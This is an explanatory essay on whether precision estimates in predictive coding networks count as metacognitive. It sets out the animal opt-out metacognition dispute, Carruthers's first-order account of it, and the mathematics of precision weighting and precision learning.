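# Are precision estimates in predictive coding networks first-order? The animal metacognition dispute applied to precision weighting

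## The question, the animal test and the terms

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognition. People show it when they notice that they have forgotten a name, or hold back an answer until they have checked it. Psychologists have tested other animals for it since the mid-1990s, and philosophers disagree about what the results mean. Some think the animals monitor their own minds, while others think the animals respond only to the world and to the actions open to them. A parallel question arises for predictive coding networks, which are models of the brain that estimate how reliable their own signals are. Some of these models run as computer programs.

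### One opt-out trial

A monkey judges whether a box of lit pixels on a screen is sparse or dense. A correct answer earns food, and a wrong one brings a time-out, during which the monkey can earn nothing. The monkey can also make a third response, which cancels the trial and avoids the risk of a time-out. Psychologists call this the uncertainty response, or opting out. In *The uncertain response in humans and animals*, Smith, Shields and colleagues gave people and animals a visual task of this kind in which opting out led to an easier trial. Other experimenters give a small reward for opting out, or just move on to the next trial.

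In *Animal Metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) find two features in all these designs. The experimenter mixes easy and hard trials so that something like uncertainty can occur, and the animal can decline any trial it chooses.

Monkeys tend to answer the plainly sparse and dense boxes and skip the ones in between. The range they skip depends on the animal. One monkey in the 2009 review worked with 26 levels of density, and the experimenters had set the boundary between sparse and dense at levels 13 and 14. The monkey switched from "sparse" to "dense" at around level 9, and it skipped most often there. It skipped levels 6 and 13 equally often, although its answers were right 95% of the time at level 6 and only 24% of the time at level 13. It skipped more often when a box was closer to its own switching point, and its past errors predicted its skipping poorly.

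The obvious reading is that the monkey knows when it does not know. People who take the same tests produce very similar curves and say that they skip trials because they feel unsure. *Uncertainty Monitoring and Metacognition by Animals* presents this similarity as among the strongest between human and animal performance. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) goes furthest. It reports that in a memory version of the test, monkeys opted out far more often on trials where the experimenter had shown them nothing to remember, and it comments, "They knew they did not know." An earlier paper from the same research programme, *The comparative psychology of uncertainty monitoring and metacognition* (Smith, Shields and Washburn, 2004), credited the animals with a controlled decision process but left open whether they have any feeling of knowing or not knowing.

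On a deflationary reading, the monkey may simply have learned to avoid borderline boxes because they have led to errors and time-outs, much as it would avoid a fruit that had once made it sick. Later experiments have made that explanation hard to sustain for the best cases. But ruling out simple conditioning does not establish that the animal has any view of its own mind, and the reason lies in the signal it uses.

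J. David Smith, the psychologist behind much of this work, took up that problem for a memory test in which a monkey saw four pictures and then had to report whether a fifth had been among them. According to Smith (2003), in *Why Cognitive Psychologists Should Know Comparative Psychology*, the likely signal is the strength of the memory trace that the fifth picture contacts. Trace strength can be represented as a line with two cut-off points. The monkey answers "there" above the upper cut-off, "not there" below the lower one, and opts out between them. The sparse-dense task has the same structure, with apparent density along the line and a cut-off on either side of the monkey's switching point.

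This diagram fits the data well but doesn't settle the dispute. Smith and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that it would fit a person's fully conscious, spoken reports of doubt just as well, and also some performances that rest only on conditioning. Even if everyone agrees that the monkey responds to trace strength, Smith thought one could decide "either way" whether that is metacognition, so much depends on the definitions.

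### Why precision looks similar

A predictive coding network constantly predicts its incoming signals, and the prediction error is the difference between the actual signal and the predicted one. Precision is the inverse of the variance of that error, and errors that vary widely have low precision. The network multiplies each error by its estimated precision, so unreliable errors change its picture of the world only a little.

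The monkey acts on its judgement when the evidence is clear and holds back when it is not, much as the network gives a signal more weight when its errors are steady and less when they are erratic. In both, something inside the system appears to evaluate the system's own information, and what happens next depends on that evaluation.

In *Conscious self-evidencing*, the philosopher Jakob Hohwy describes the part of the system that models uncertainty as being without access to the actual causes of sensory input. It tracks only how uncertainty rises and falls within the system, and it acts by increasing or decreasing the influence of prediction errors. He suggests that this constant internal monitoring could underlie people's introspective awareness of their own mental representations.

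Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, describe a proposal by Nick Yeung and Christopher Summerfield that people judge their confidence from the precision of a neural representation at that moment. But precision and confidence are different quantities. Confidence is an estimate of the probability that a particular decision is correct. A monkey could have a very precise estimate of a box's density and little confidence in its decision, because the density falls exactly on its switching point. In one model that Fleming and colleagues discuss, confidence is the mean of the sensory estimate divided by its standard deviation. If the mean measures the distance from the boundary between two answers, a mean of zero gives zero confidence however small the standard deviation is.

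### States about the world and states about states

A *first-order state* is one whose content concerns the world, the body or available actions. The monkey's perception that the box is sparse is first-order, as are its hunger and its expectation that pressing the "dense" key now will probably bring a time-out. That expectation could lead the monkey to skip even though it contains nothing about the monkey's mind. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, attribute a similar proposal to the philosopher Peter Carruthers and his co-author David Williams, who argue that animals may weigh the risks of acting, or react to anxiety, without any awareness of being uncertain.

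A *metarepresentation* is a representation about another representation, such as the belief that one's memory of a picture is faint. The other representation need not be one's own, or even mental. Someone who thinks that a map puts a bridge in the wrong place also has a metarepresentation.

The word "uncertainty" covers both kinds of state, so the difference between them is easy to overlook. A monkey whose evidence favours neither answer is uncertain in one sense, but it may not represent that it is uncertain. Subias and colleagues credit the psychologist Josef Perner with the point that being in a state and knowing that one is in it are very hard to tell apart from behaviour. For example, either could lead the monkey to press the same key.

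*Metacognition* is the monitoring and control of one's own cognition. Fleming and colleagues give the example of a student who notices her weak grasp of an exam topic (monitoring) and goes to the library to revise it (control). The student presumably thinks that she does not understand the topic, which is a metarepresentation, but researchers dispute whether all metacognition needs such thoughts. Carruthers has tied metacognition in the full sense to metarepresentation. The philosopher Joëlle Proust defends a procedural kind that works through feedback and feelings, such as a feeling of uncertainty, and needs no concepts of mental states. Researchers disagree less than they used to about the behaviour itself. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, though researchers still debate whether the procedural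 kind deserves the prefix "meta".

A *self-representing state* is a state that represents itself. The sentence "This sentence has five words" represents itself, and so would a perception of an apple that was also about that very perception. This condition is stricter than one state being about another. When a person believes that a memory of a face is faint, the belief is about the memory and the memory is about the face. Neither is about itself, even though both belong to the same mind.

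### Three meanings of "second-order"

Writers on precision often call it second-order, and the word has at least three meanings in this literature.

The first sense is statistical. The mean of a set of readings is a first-order statistic, and the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a second-order one. Precision is the inverse of a variance, so it is second-order in this sense by definition. This implies nothing about minds, since the variance of July rainfall in Bergen is also second-order and is a fact about rain.

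A process is second-order in the architectural sense when it monitors another process. Fleming and colleagues describe two artificial neural networks, one that performs a task and another that receives information about that performance and uses it to generate confidence reports. A simpler example is the automatic volume control in a radio, which measures the strength of the received signal and adjusts the amplification accordingly. Precision weighting is second-order in this sense wherever one part of a network estimates the variance of errors that another part computes.

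The semantic sense concerns content: a state is second-order if it is about another representation. This is the sense that matters for metarepresentation.

An architecture that contains a monitor does not automatically have second-order content. The clearest support for this is Fleming and colleagues' distinction between the level of a representation and the order of a behaviour. They call a behaviour second-order when it is a decision that depends on another of the subject's responses, past or future. If a person says that a light flashed and then rates her confidence in that answer, the rating is a second-order behaviour. Opting out, taken alone, is first-order by this definition. But she might base the rating on how bright the flash looked, which is information about the light and not about her decision. Brain damage can impair people's confidence ratings without impairing their performance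 on the task itself, which suggests that partly separate representations guide the two. Fleming and colleagues note that even this does not show that the representation behind the ratings is a metarepresentation.

The following argument equivocates on "second-order": precision is second-order, and a second-order state is about another representation, so a network that estimates precision represents its own representations. The first premise is true in the statistical sense and the second in the semantic sense, but no single sense makes both true by definition. Reading the first premise in the architectural sense does not help, because the volume control is second-order in that sense and few people would say that it represents a representation.

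The conclusion could still be true, but it would need its own argument. Hohwy does not present the step as a deduction. He says that "second-order statistical modelling" could underwrite introspection-like states, and that perhaps only some systems can form explicit beliefs about their internal monitoring. The argument would have to settle what the precision estimate represents. Imagine a network whose visual errors become erratic in fog, so that its estimate of visual precision drops. The lower estimate might represent that the network's own visual signals are currently unreliable, or it might equally represent that visibility in the environment is poor, which is a first-order content. The number and its effect on the network are the same under both descriptions.

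### What is at stake for theories of consciousness

Self-representational theories hold that a conscious state represents itself. On this view, someone who consciously sees an apple is in a state that represents both the apple and the seeing of it. The view descends from Franz Brentano, and Uriah Kriegel has defended it more recently. Higher-order theories hold instead that a separate state, typically a thought, represents the seeing.

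A network's precision estimates therefore matter to self-representational theories only if they represent themselves. Showing that they are about the network's prediction errors would not be enough, because an error and an estimate of its reliability appear to be two separate states, which would make the estimate an ordinary metarepresentation. A higher-order theorist might find a use for that, but it would not meet the requirement of a self-representational theory. Finding that precision estimates are first-order would not show that a system lacks consciousness either, since many theories of consciousness don't require self-representation.

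One could narrow the gap by arguing that the estimate and its precision are parts of a single state. Neuroscience offers some support for this. Fleming and colleagues mention coding models in which one pattern of cortical firing carries both the mean and the covariance of a probability distribution. But a distribution over the possible densities of a box at first sight represents the box, and its spread indicates which densities remain possible. Anyone who claims that the spread is about the firing pattern that carries it has to explain what gives it that content.

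## How a predictive coding network estimates and uses precision

When a prediction and an observation disagree, a predictive coding network settles on an estimate between them, and precision determines where that estimate falls. In the simplest case, where a single layer estimates a single quantity, the calculation can be done by hand.

### Weighing an observation against a prediction

Suppose a network estimates the distance to a tree. It predicts 10 metres, and its camera then gives a reading of 16. The network looks for the estimate that minimises a quantity known as free energy. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2022), in *Predictive Coding*, a review of the field, derive the formula from the assumption that readings and true values both scatter around their predicted values in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. For one layer it comes to

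F = ½ [ πₛ(o − μ)² + πₚ(μ − m)² − ln πₛ − ln πₚ ] + constant

Here o is the observation (16), m is the prior mean, or what the network predicted beforehand (10), and μ is the estimate, which the network can change. The sensory prediction error, εₛ, is o − μ, and the prior prediction error, εₚ, is μ − m. Their precisions are πₛ and πₚ, and ln is the natural logarithm. In this example the network predicts that the observation will equal its estimate. If the prediction were a more complicated function of the estimate, the slope of that function would also multiply the sensory error.

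To reduce F, the network moves μ in whichever direction makes F fall. The derivative of the sensory term with respect to μ is −πₛ(o − μ), and the derivative of the prior term is πₚ(μ − m). Reversing the signs gives the update:

dμ/dt = πₛεₛ − πₚεₚ

This is precision weighting. The reading pulls the estimate up in proportion to its error times its precision, and the prior pulls it back down in the same way. The estimate stops moving when the two pulls are equal, which happens at

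μ = (πₛo + πₚm) / (πₛ + πₚ)

Suppose the prior has a precision of 1. On a clear day the sensory precision might be 3, and the estimate settles at (48 + 10) / 4 = 14.5 metres. In fog it might be 0.5, and the estimate settles at (8 + 10) / 1.5 = 12 metres. The reading and the prediction are the same in both cases. Only the ratio of the precisions affects the final estimate, so precisions of 6 and 2 would also give 14.5 metres, though the network would get there faster.

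At the clear-day resting point, both weighted errors are 4.5, but the raw errors are 1.5 for the reading and 4.5 for the prior. The raw error is larger where precision is lower. *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks* (Bindra and Panwar, 2026) shows that this relationship can control which layers of a network learn. If connection weights change in proportion to raw errors, a difference in precision between layers concentrates learning in some of them. Weight changes based on precision-weighted errors don't have this effect. In tests where a network learned new handwritten digits, concentrating the learning cut the median loss of accuracy on old digits from 23.8 to 0.45 percentage points.

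### Learning how large errors usually are

The example took the precisions as given, but a network can learn them by minimising the same free energy. For a single error ε with precision π, the relevant part of F is ½(πε² − ln π). Lowering the precision shrinks the first term, because it discounts the error. Raising the precision shrinks the second. Without the logarithm, the network could reduce its free energy by driving every precision to zero and ignoring all its errors. Differentiating with respect to π and reversing the sign gives the learning rule:

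dπ/dt = ½(1/π − ε²)

The term 1/π is the variance, which is the average squared error that the current precision implies. If the actual squared error is smaller, precision rises, and if it is larger, precision falls. Over many errors the changes cancel out when 1/π equals the mean squared error, so the fixed point is

π = 1 / (mean of ε²)

If four errors are 2, −1, 3 and −2, their squares are 4, 1, 9 and 4, which average 4.5, so the precision settles at 1/4.5, or about 0.22. At this fixed point, individual errors still affect the precision. The error of 3 pushes it down by 2.25 units, the error of −1 pushes it up by 1.75, and the other two push it up by 0.25 each, so the effects sum to zero.

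Millidge and colleagues derive the rule for the variance instead of the precision. They describe the fixed point as the variance of the *precision-weighted* errors, but their gradient averages zero when the variance equals the mean square of the raw errors, as in the calculation above.

The rule measures errors from the prediction, not from their own average. The four errors average 0.5, so the network's predictions are slightly too low. That bias accounts for 0.25 of the 4.5, and the scatter accounts for the other 4.25. A low precision can therefore come from a noisy signal, a poor prediction or both, and the cause can't be identified from the precision alone. If the errors shrink to zero, the precision grows without limit unless the designer caps it.

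### Four ways to set precision

Few working networks use even this rule. They differ a good deal in what sets the precision, which affects what a precision signal could be said to track.

In the simplest networks, the designer fixes precision in advance. *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters* (Baskakovs, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the large majority of predictive coding networks for machine learning set the precision matrix to the identity. This gives every error a precision of 1 and treats the errors as uncorrelated. *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen-Pollack Feedback Alignment* (2026) and *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex* (2025) both describe such networks. If the tree network worked this way, it would settle on 13 metres in any weather. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive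 Coding Neural Networks* (2025) proposes precisions that change from one time step to the next, but the designers still choose the schedule. Millidge and colleagues suggest that evolution may have fixed a very high precision for hunger and pain signals in animals, so that an organism cannot learn to ignore them.

A network can instead learn precision by keeping a running average of its squared errors. After each error, it moves its estimate of the variance a fraction of the way towards the latest squared error, and the precision is the inverse of that estimate. If the estimate is 4.5 and the fraction is one tenth, an error of 6 raises the variance to 4.5 + 0.1 × (36 − 4.5) = 7.65, so the precision drops from 0.22 to 0.13. Precision learned this way depends on the network's past errors and lags behind changes in noise. At this step size, the gap between the estimate and a new level of noise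 takes about seven readings to halve, so the network goes on discounting good readings for a while after the fog lifts. Millidge and colleagues note that theorists often treat precision as a slowly changing quantity like this, comparable to the strength of a synapse, and that few researchers have studied learnable precision in large networks.

The lag disappears if the network computes precision from its current higher-level state. Granier, Petrovici and colleagues (2024) propose in *Confidence and second-order errors in cortical circuits* that the cerebral cortex does this. In their model, each area sends the area below it a prediction of the lower area's activity and a precision for that prediction. If r is the activity of the higher area, the prediction is Wr and the precision is Ar, where W and A are separate sets of connection weights. The weights change slowly, but the precision changes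 as soon as r does.

In the tree example, suppose one higher-level unit is active in clear weather and another in fog, and their weights for sensory precision are 3 and 0.5. When activity shifts from the first unit to the second, the estimate drops from 14.5 metres to 12, although no weight has changed and no new errors have accumulated. The same arrangement can give different precisions to different features of one object. *Precision estimation and second-order errors in cortical circuits* (Granier, Petrovici and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, gives the example of a "cucumber" unit that predicts colour with high precision and size with low precision, since cucumbers are reliably green but vary in length.

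These precisions can be wrong, and the model's most distinctive feature is a signal that corrects them. The second-order error compares the squared error that the precision implied with the one that occurred:

δ = ½(1/π − ε²)

This is the same expression as the learning rule for precision, but Granier and colleagues treat it as a signal that neurons carry. In their model, the signal adjusts the weights A so that the higher-level state comes to predict the right precision. It also travels up the hierarchy and changes the higher-level state itself.

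Suppose the clear-weather unit is active and the sensory error is 2. A precision of 3 implies a squared error of about 0.33, but the actual one is 4, so δ is about −1.83. This lowers each weather unit's activity in proportion to its weight, so it affects the clear-weather unit six times as strongly as the fog unit. If both units predict the same distance, the ordinary prediction error is the same for both, but the second-order error shifts the balance towards fog, so the network infers the weather from the size of its errors.

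Baskakovs and colleagues reach a similar design from hierarchical Gaussian filters, models with both a mean and a precision for every quantity they estimate. A unit in their network can have a "volatility parent", a higher unit whose value sets the lower unit's expected variance. Squared prediction errors update this parent. Without volatility parents, the precisions still change during training, but they converge on values that depend on the network's structure and not on its accuracy. A quantity called "precision" can therefore vary without tracking how well the network predicts. Baskakovs and colleagues switched off volatility-based precision learning for their main comparisons of speed and accuracy, so those comparisons do not test whether error-driven precision helps.

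### What the cortical model has and has not shown

The clearest demonstration of second-order errors is a very small network. Granier and colleagues gave it two units for the coordinates of a point and two for the point's class. They drew 1,000 points from each of two classes that had the same centre and differed only in spread. In one version of the task, which the preprint describes in full, the first class had a variance of 1 along the horizontal axis and ¼ along the vertical, and the second class had the reverse. They trained the network by supplying each point with its class, then tested it by supplying only the point and reading off the more active class unit.

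A standard predictive coding network of the same size cannot solve this task, because it picks the class whose centre is nearest and both centres are in the same place. The network with second-order errors classified the points almost as well as the best possible method. It chose the class whose predicted spread in each direction best matched the point's distance from the centre.

Other simulations tested parts of the model separately. In one, the weights A learned the right precisions for a range of contexts in a network with 100 units in each of two areas. The preprint shows that the errors were calculated from the true means, so the network did not have to learn what to predict and how precisely at the same time. In another, the network combined noisy data with prior knowledge. The experimenters supplied the correct precision weights, so this simulation tested how the network uses precision,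 not how it learns it.

All of this concerns computer models, and the claims about brains are predictions. Granier and colleagues list ten, including that certain inhibitory neurons carry the precision signal and that a class of excitatory neurons in the upper layers of the cortex carries second-order errors. They cite one finding that fits the model, in which activity rises in one type of inhibitory neuron and falls in another as a stimulus repeats. They report no recordings of their own and warn readers not to take their diagram of the second-order circuit too literally.

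One of the model's ten predictions would provide a direct test. A subject sees lines tilted at 38, 40 and 42 degrees in one context, and at 10, 40 and 70 degrees in another. The average tilt is 40 degrees in both, so the subject has to identify the context from how much the tilts vary. The model predicts that second-order errors will occur and drive the subject's inference about the context.

### Attention as the optimisation of precision

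In psychology, precision is best known for its role in a theory of attention. The neuroscientist Karl Friston describes attention as "simply the process of optimizing precision during hierarchical inference" (quoted in Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole, 2017, *Attention in the predictive mind*), and Hohwy defends the same view. On this account, attending to something means raising the gain on the prediction errors that come from it, because one expects those errors to be reliable.

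The theory works well for cued attention. In a classic experiment, an arrow on a screen points to the corner where a target will probably appear. On the theory's account, as Ransom and Fazelpour describe it in *Three Problems for the Predictive Coding Theory of Attention*, people learn over many trials that errors from the corner the arrow points to are likely to be informative. The arrow then raises the gain on those errors, so people revise their picture of the screen more quickly when the target appears there. Millidge and colleagues report that models with precision weighting reproduce the main results of such experiments.

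Voluntary attention is harder to explain. Ransom and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen showed people two overlapping films, one of a hand-clapping game and one of a ball game. Viewers could easily follow either film and switch between them at will. Neither film was clearer, and nothing in the viewers' experience suggested that one was about to become more reliable. If attention only tracks expected precision, nothing explains why it moves when the viewer decides to switch films.

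Defenders can reply that the expectation is self-fulfilling, because turning up the gain on the ball game lifts its signal above the background noise and so makes it more precise. But before the switch, the viewer could expect either film to become more precise if she attended to it, so the expectation cannot explain why she picked the ball game. Ransom and colleagues conclude that something other than expected precision must set the gain in such cases.

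Clark (2017), in *Predictions, precision, and agentive attention*, replies that voluntary attention comes from a changing set of beliefs, and that the objection wrongly traces it to unanalysed desires. This reply helps only if one can say which belief changed without mentioning the decision that the belief is meant to explain. Ransom and colleagues had already considered a standing belief of the form "I attend to what I decide to attend to" and rejected it as circular.

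Searching raises another difficulty. When someone looks for her keys, every other object conflicts with the hypothesis "these are my keys" and produces large errors. Ransom and Fazelpour argue that raising the gain on those errors would draw attention to all the wrong objects. Hohwy replied that precision weights must sum to one, so raising the gain on key-like features lowers it on everything else. That seems a fair answer for features the keys do not share with their surroundings.

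Hohwy's answer to their third problem concedes more. A woman walks past a yard where an unfriendly Doberman is loose one day in twenty. She watches the yard every day because the dog frightens her, although she does not expect a signal from it. Hohwy suggested that uncertainty about when the dog will appear justifies watching, and that she also learns how bad it would be to miss the dog. How bad a miss would be is not a fact about a signal's reliability, though Hohwy hopes to express it in terms of long-run prediction error.

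Millidge and colleagues raise mathematical doubts about equating precision with attention. Precision learned by the learning rule measures the variance of the input, but attention can be grabbed by either a strobe light, which has high variance, or a constant block of bright colour, which has low variance. Attention can also shift much faster than a slowly learned average. Computing precision from current activity, as in the cortical model, solves the speed problem but does not explain what selects one film over the other.

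These objections count against the claim that attention is nothing more than precision weighting. They are compatible with precision weighting being the means by which attention takes effect once something has directed it. They also bear on what the signals mean. If Ransom and colleagues are right, a signal can increase the gain on some errors without representing how precise those errors are.

### Why precision is not confidence in a decision

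Granier and colleagues use the word "confidence" for what the preprint called precision, but say they do not mean a metacognitive or subjective feeling of confidence. Precision and metacognitive confidence can move in opposite directions. Suppose the network has to decide whether the tree is nearer or farther than 14 metres. For Gaussian signals, the precision of the combined estimate is the sum of the two precisions. On the clear day this is 3 + 1 = 4, giving a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The estimate of 14.5 metres lies one standard deviation beyond the boundary, so the answer "farther" has about an 84% probability of being correct.

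In fog the combined precision is only 1.5, so the standard deviation is about 0.82 metres. The estimate is 12, almost two and a half standard deviations short of the boundary. Under the network's model, the answer "nearer" has a probability of about 99%. The decision is more confident even though the signal is less precise, because the network relies more on a prior that lies well to one side of the boundary.

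To calculate confidence, a system needs its estimate, the precision of that estimate, the boundary and the answer it has chosen. Millidge and colleagues represent the basic predictive coding network's final estimate as a single point with no spread, so the network has a precision for each incoming error but none for that estimate. The network of Baskakovs and colleagues keeps a precision for its estimates, but something would still have to compare those estimates with a boundary. Granier and colleagues think that subjective confidence might emerge from signals like the ones they describe. Experiments would have to test whether people's expectations about precision affect their confidence.

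## Carruthers: strength, gating and risk are enough

A monkey that opts out at the right moments behaves as though it had worked out how likely its answer was to be correct. Peter Carruthers has argued since 2003 that such a monkey needs to represent only the box, the keys and what usually follows from pressing them. He has changed the details several times, with different co-authors, and in 2022 he accepted that animals have a minimal kind of metacognition, but not that the opt-out tests show it.

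### Strong and weak beliefs

Carruthers first set out the idea in a short reply to Smith and colleagues. They had offered two explanations of why monkeys opt out, conditioning and uncertainty monitoring. Carruthers proposed that the monkeys might be thinking flexibly, but only about the world.

In 2008 Carruthers developed the proposal by assuming that beliefs and desires come in degrees. The degree belongs to the state, not to its content. A person may believe firmly or weakly that it will rain, but either way the belief is about the weather, and she doesn't have to think about her belief for it to be weak.

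Comstock and Bauer (2018), in *Getting It Together*, list the states that Carruthers attributes to a monkey looking at a box of middling density. The monkey strongly believes that pressing "dense" for a dense box brings food, and it strongly wants food. It also strongly believes that pressing "dense" for a sparse box brings a time-out, and it strongly wants to avoid one. It weakly believes that the box is dense and weakly believes that it is sparse. The weak belief that the box is dense combines with the desire for food to produce a weak desire to press "dense", while the weak belief that it is sparse combines with the desire to avoid a time-out to produce a weak desire not to press "dense". The "sparse" key creates the same conflict, with the roles of the two weak beliefs swapped. The third key creates no conflict, because the monkey can be sure that pressing it ends the trial without a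 time-out, whatever the density.

If perception is noisy, the strengths of an animal's desires will waver. When two desires are nearly equal in strength, an animal that always acted on the stronger one would often act on a passing fluctuation. Carruthers therefore proposed a *gatekeeping mechanism*. When two conflicting plans are too close in strength, it blocks "the one that happens to be strongest at that moment" and starts a search for more information (quoted in Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, 2009, *Metacognition is Prior*).

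Suppose the gate opens only if one plan's strength exceeds the other's by at least 0.1. For a plainly dense box, the plans might have strengths of 0.9 and 0.1, and the monkey presses "dense" at once. For a borderline box, the strengths might be 0.52 and 0.48, so the monkey hesitates and looks again. If looking again doesn't help, it can press the third key.

### The opt-out choice as a calculation

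Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, explain skipping in terms of risk. A monkey facing a hard box foresees that neither answer is likely to bring food and that a mistake will bring a boring time-out. Skipping leads straight to the next trial, so it looks better.

This choice can be written as a sum. Let food be worth 1, a time-out −2 and skipping 0. If p is the probability that the monkey's preferred answer is right, the expected value of giving that answer is

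p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

Answering is better than skipping only if its expected value is above 0, which requires p to exceed 2/3. When p is 0.9, answering is worth 0.7, so the monkey should answer. When p is 0.6, answering is worth −0.2, so it should skip.

The monkey's chance of being right if it answers "dense" is the chance that the box is dense, which it could represent in the same way as it represents that a fruit is probably ripe. It may not need to represent a probability at all, since a weaker belief could make the prospect of food less motivating. Either way, every term in the sum stands for the box, a key press or an outcome. Since p is also confidence as defined earlier, Carruthers can grant that monkeys have confidence in their decisions while denying that they represent their own minds.

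The threshold depends on the payoffs. If food is worth r, a time-out costs t and skipping is worth s, the monkey should answer only when

p > (s + t) / (r + t)

A reward of 0.25 for skipping would raise the threshold in the example from 2/3 to 3/4. An animal that counted each time-out as a loss of only 0.5 would have a threshold of 1/3. With two possible answers, its better guess is right at least half the time, so it should never skip. But with six, a blind guess has an expected value of −0.25, so skipping is better than guessing blindly. Carruthers and Brendan Ritchie suggested in 2012 that capuchin monkeys rarely opt out because they are less sensitive to risk. Capuchins did begin to opt out adaptively when experimenters gave them six options instead of two.

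Watson (2024), in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, uses a similar choice to model evolution. Individuals can take a fixed payoff or try for a larger one by solving a task. Two of their traits evolve, which Watson calls bias and metacognition. The payoffs alone cannot justify the label "metacognition", because they would be the same for an animal that judged only how hard the task was.

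The sum matches real behaviour only if p is the monkey's own estimate, however mistaken. The monkey whose switching point was at level 9 of 26 density levels got only 24% of its answers right at level 13, so answering there would have been worth −1.28 with the payoffs above. Yet it skipped that level no more often than level 6, where it was nearly always right. A monkey to which level 13 looked fairly dense would have done the same, but one that had learned how often it failed at each level would have skipped level 13 far more. The first-order explanation therefore fits this animal only if its sense of risk came from how the box looked and not from a record of its results at each density.

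Associative models have more trouble with this pattern, and Carruthers does not defend them. In a purely associative model, the animal can skip a box without expecting anything, whereas the monkey in Carruthers's account represents an action, predicts its result and evaluates the prediction. If time-outs suddenly became longer, this monkey could raise its threshold for every box at once, while an animal that relied on association alone would first need more bad experiences. Experiments that rule out simple conditioning therefore do not rule out Carruthers's explanation. Carruthers and Williams accept that monkeys and many other animals make flexible decisions under executive control.

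### Feelings about actions

Carruthers later judged that his 2008 explanation had neglected emotion, and with Ritchie he gave feelings a central part. He summarises the result in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, a comment published in 2014. The monkey rehearses an available action in working memory, the short-term store that holds information in use. For instance, it might represent itself pressing "dense". Drawing on its knowledge of the task, it appraises the action as unlikely to succeed. The brain's evaluative systems then produce a negative feeling directed at the imagined press, which makes it seem a bad option. Carruthers doesn't mention a gatekeeper in this summary, and the feeling could fill that role by holding the action back.

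The explanation remains first-order because the feeling is about an action. Someone who dreads walking along an icy path has a feeling about the walk, even if she would later say that she felt unsure of her footing. Likewise, the monkey's bad feeling is about pressing a key. The feeling depends on the monkey's uncertainty about the box but does not represent that uncertainty.

This version is also easier to test. If animals opt out by rehearsing actions, a second task that competes for attention should interfere with opting out. Carruthers points out that Smith and colleagues found such interference in macaques. That result favours a process that needs attention over an automatic one, but an animal reflecting on its own uncertainty would presumably need attention too.

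A second prediction separates the two explanations better. People who have difficulty representing mental states, as many autistic people do, should still opt out at the right times if their working memory is intact. But their explicit judgements of their own uncertainty should be less accurate. Nicholson, Carruthers and colleagues later found this pattern in autistic adults.

### Controlling a process and being about it

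All these versions rely on a distinction between controlling or monitoring a process and representing it. Some comparative psychologists have suggested that executive processes are metacognitive simply because they rank above other processes in a control hierarchy. Carruthers and Williams reply that research on people has always defined metacognition as thought *about* thought. An executive process may direct, interrupt or modify another process without representing it.

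Their main example is attention. They write that attention controls perception, yet no one regards it as metacognition, and no one should. Monitoring a perception does not require representing it as a mental state either. While a person reads in a café, part of her brain checks the conversations she is ignoring for anything relevant, and her own name may catch her attention. That system responds to what her perceptions represent, in this case someone saying her name, and it does not have to represent the perception as a state of hers.

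If this remark is right, and attention is the optimisation of precision, as Friston describes it, then optimising precision is not metacognition in itself. The precision estimates that guide the process might still be about the network's errors, but their role in controlling those errors would not show that they are.

Carruthers and Williams allow that an animal could represent its own cognition without concepts such as *belief* or *memory*. It might have something like a perception of a mental process, just as it can see a colour without a concept of that colour. Or it might think about one of its states without recognising what it is, as a person can think "that might be dangerous" about a dark shape in the forest without recognising it as a bear. In both cases the animal must still represent the process. Joëlle Proust rejects this requirement. She suggests (Proust 2019) that the Greek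 prefix in "metacognition" makes it look more natural than it is.

### Memory and curiosity

Carruthers and Williams also apply the distinction to memory tests. A monkey sees a picture and, after a delay, can either try to pick it out from several others or decline the test. Monkeys decline more often after longer delays, which some researchers take as a sign that they know they have forgotten. Carruthers and Williams think the monkey can make this choice without monitoring its memory. On their account, it tries to keep an image of the picture in working memory. If the image survives, the monkey appraises its chances as good and takes the test. If the image has decayed, declining seems better.

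A rule such as "take the test only if this picture was on the screen" would produce the right choices. A person who followed it might say, "If I could remember the picture, I took the test." Carruthers accepts this as a report about memory but doubts that the strategy itself involved any thought about memory. He and Williams also deny that acting differently with and without a memory is a procedural kind of metamemory. They argue that having a memory just is being disposed to act differently from someone who lacks it, so if that were enough for metacognition, every animal with a memory would have it.

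They explain chimpanzees' behaviour in a related test in the same way. After a correct answer, the chimpanzees tended to move to the place where food would briefly appear, and after a wrong answer they tended not to. The researchers took this as a sign of confidence. Carruthers and Williams think the behaviour requires only the judgement that the picture the chimpanzee has just touched is the one it saw earlier.

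Information-seeking needs a different explanation. A monkey that has not seen which of two containers holds food will look before it chooses. Carruthers attributes this to a *questioning attitude*, an emotion-like state whose content is a question, such as "where the food is". This state prompts the animal to search until it acquires a belief that answers the question, such as "the food is in the left container". It replaces both parts of the everyday explanation, that the monkey realises it doesn't know where the food is and therefore wants to know.

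When a hungry bird searches its memory for a food store and finds nothing, the failure triggers a questioning attitude with the content "where food is", and the bird begins to forage. The attitude is therefore sensitive to ignorance, but on the 2019 account it doesn't represent it. Carruthers compares the attitude to fear, which also prompts immediate movements and can lead to more careful planning.

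Hunger alone would not explain all such behaviour. Carruthers and Williams cite experiments in which pigeons and monkeys gave up part of a later reward to learn a few seconds early whether it was coming, although the information could not affect the outcome. This is good evidence that the animals value information, but it does not show whether their motivation has the content "whether food is coming" or "to know whether food is coming". Carruthers and Williams propose testing this in people. If information-seeking is metacognitive, judging their own confidence at the same time should disrupt it more than an equally demanding task about the world. Carruthers and Williams predict that the two tasks will disrupt it equally.

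### Is the gatekeeper already metacognitive?

Couchman, J. David Smith and colleagues argue that the gatekeeper in the 2008 account reintroduces metacognition. The gatekeeper assesses whether the outputs of first-order cognition can produce a correct response, and changes the animal's strategy when they cannot. In their view, it meets the definition of a second-order controlled process and does exactly what researchers had expected metacognition to do.

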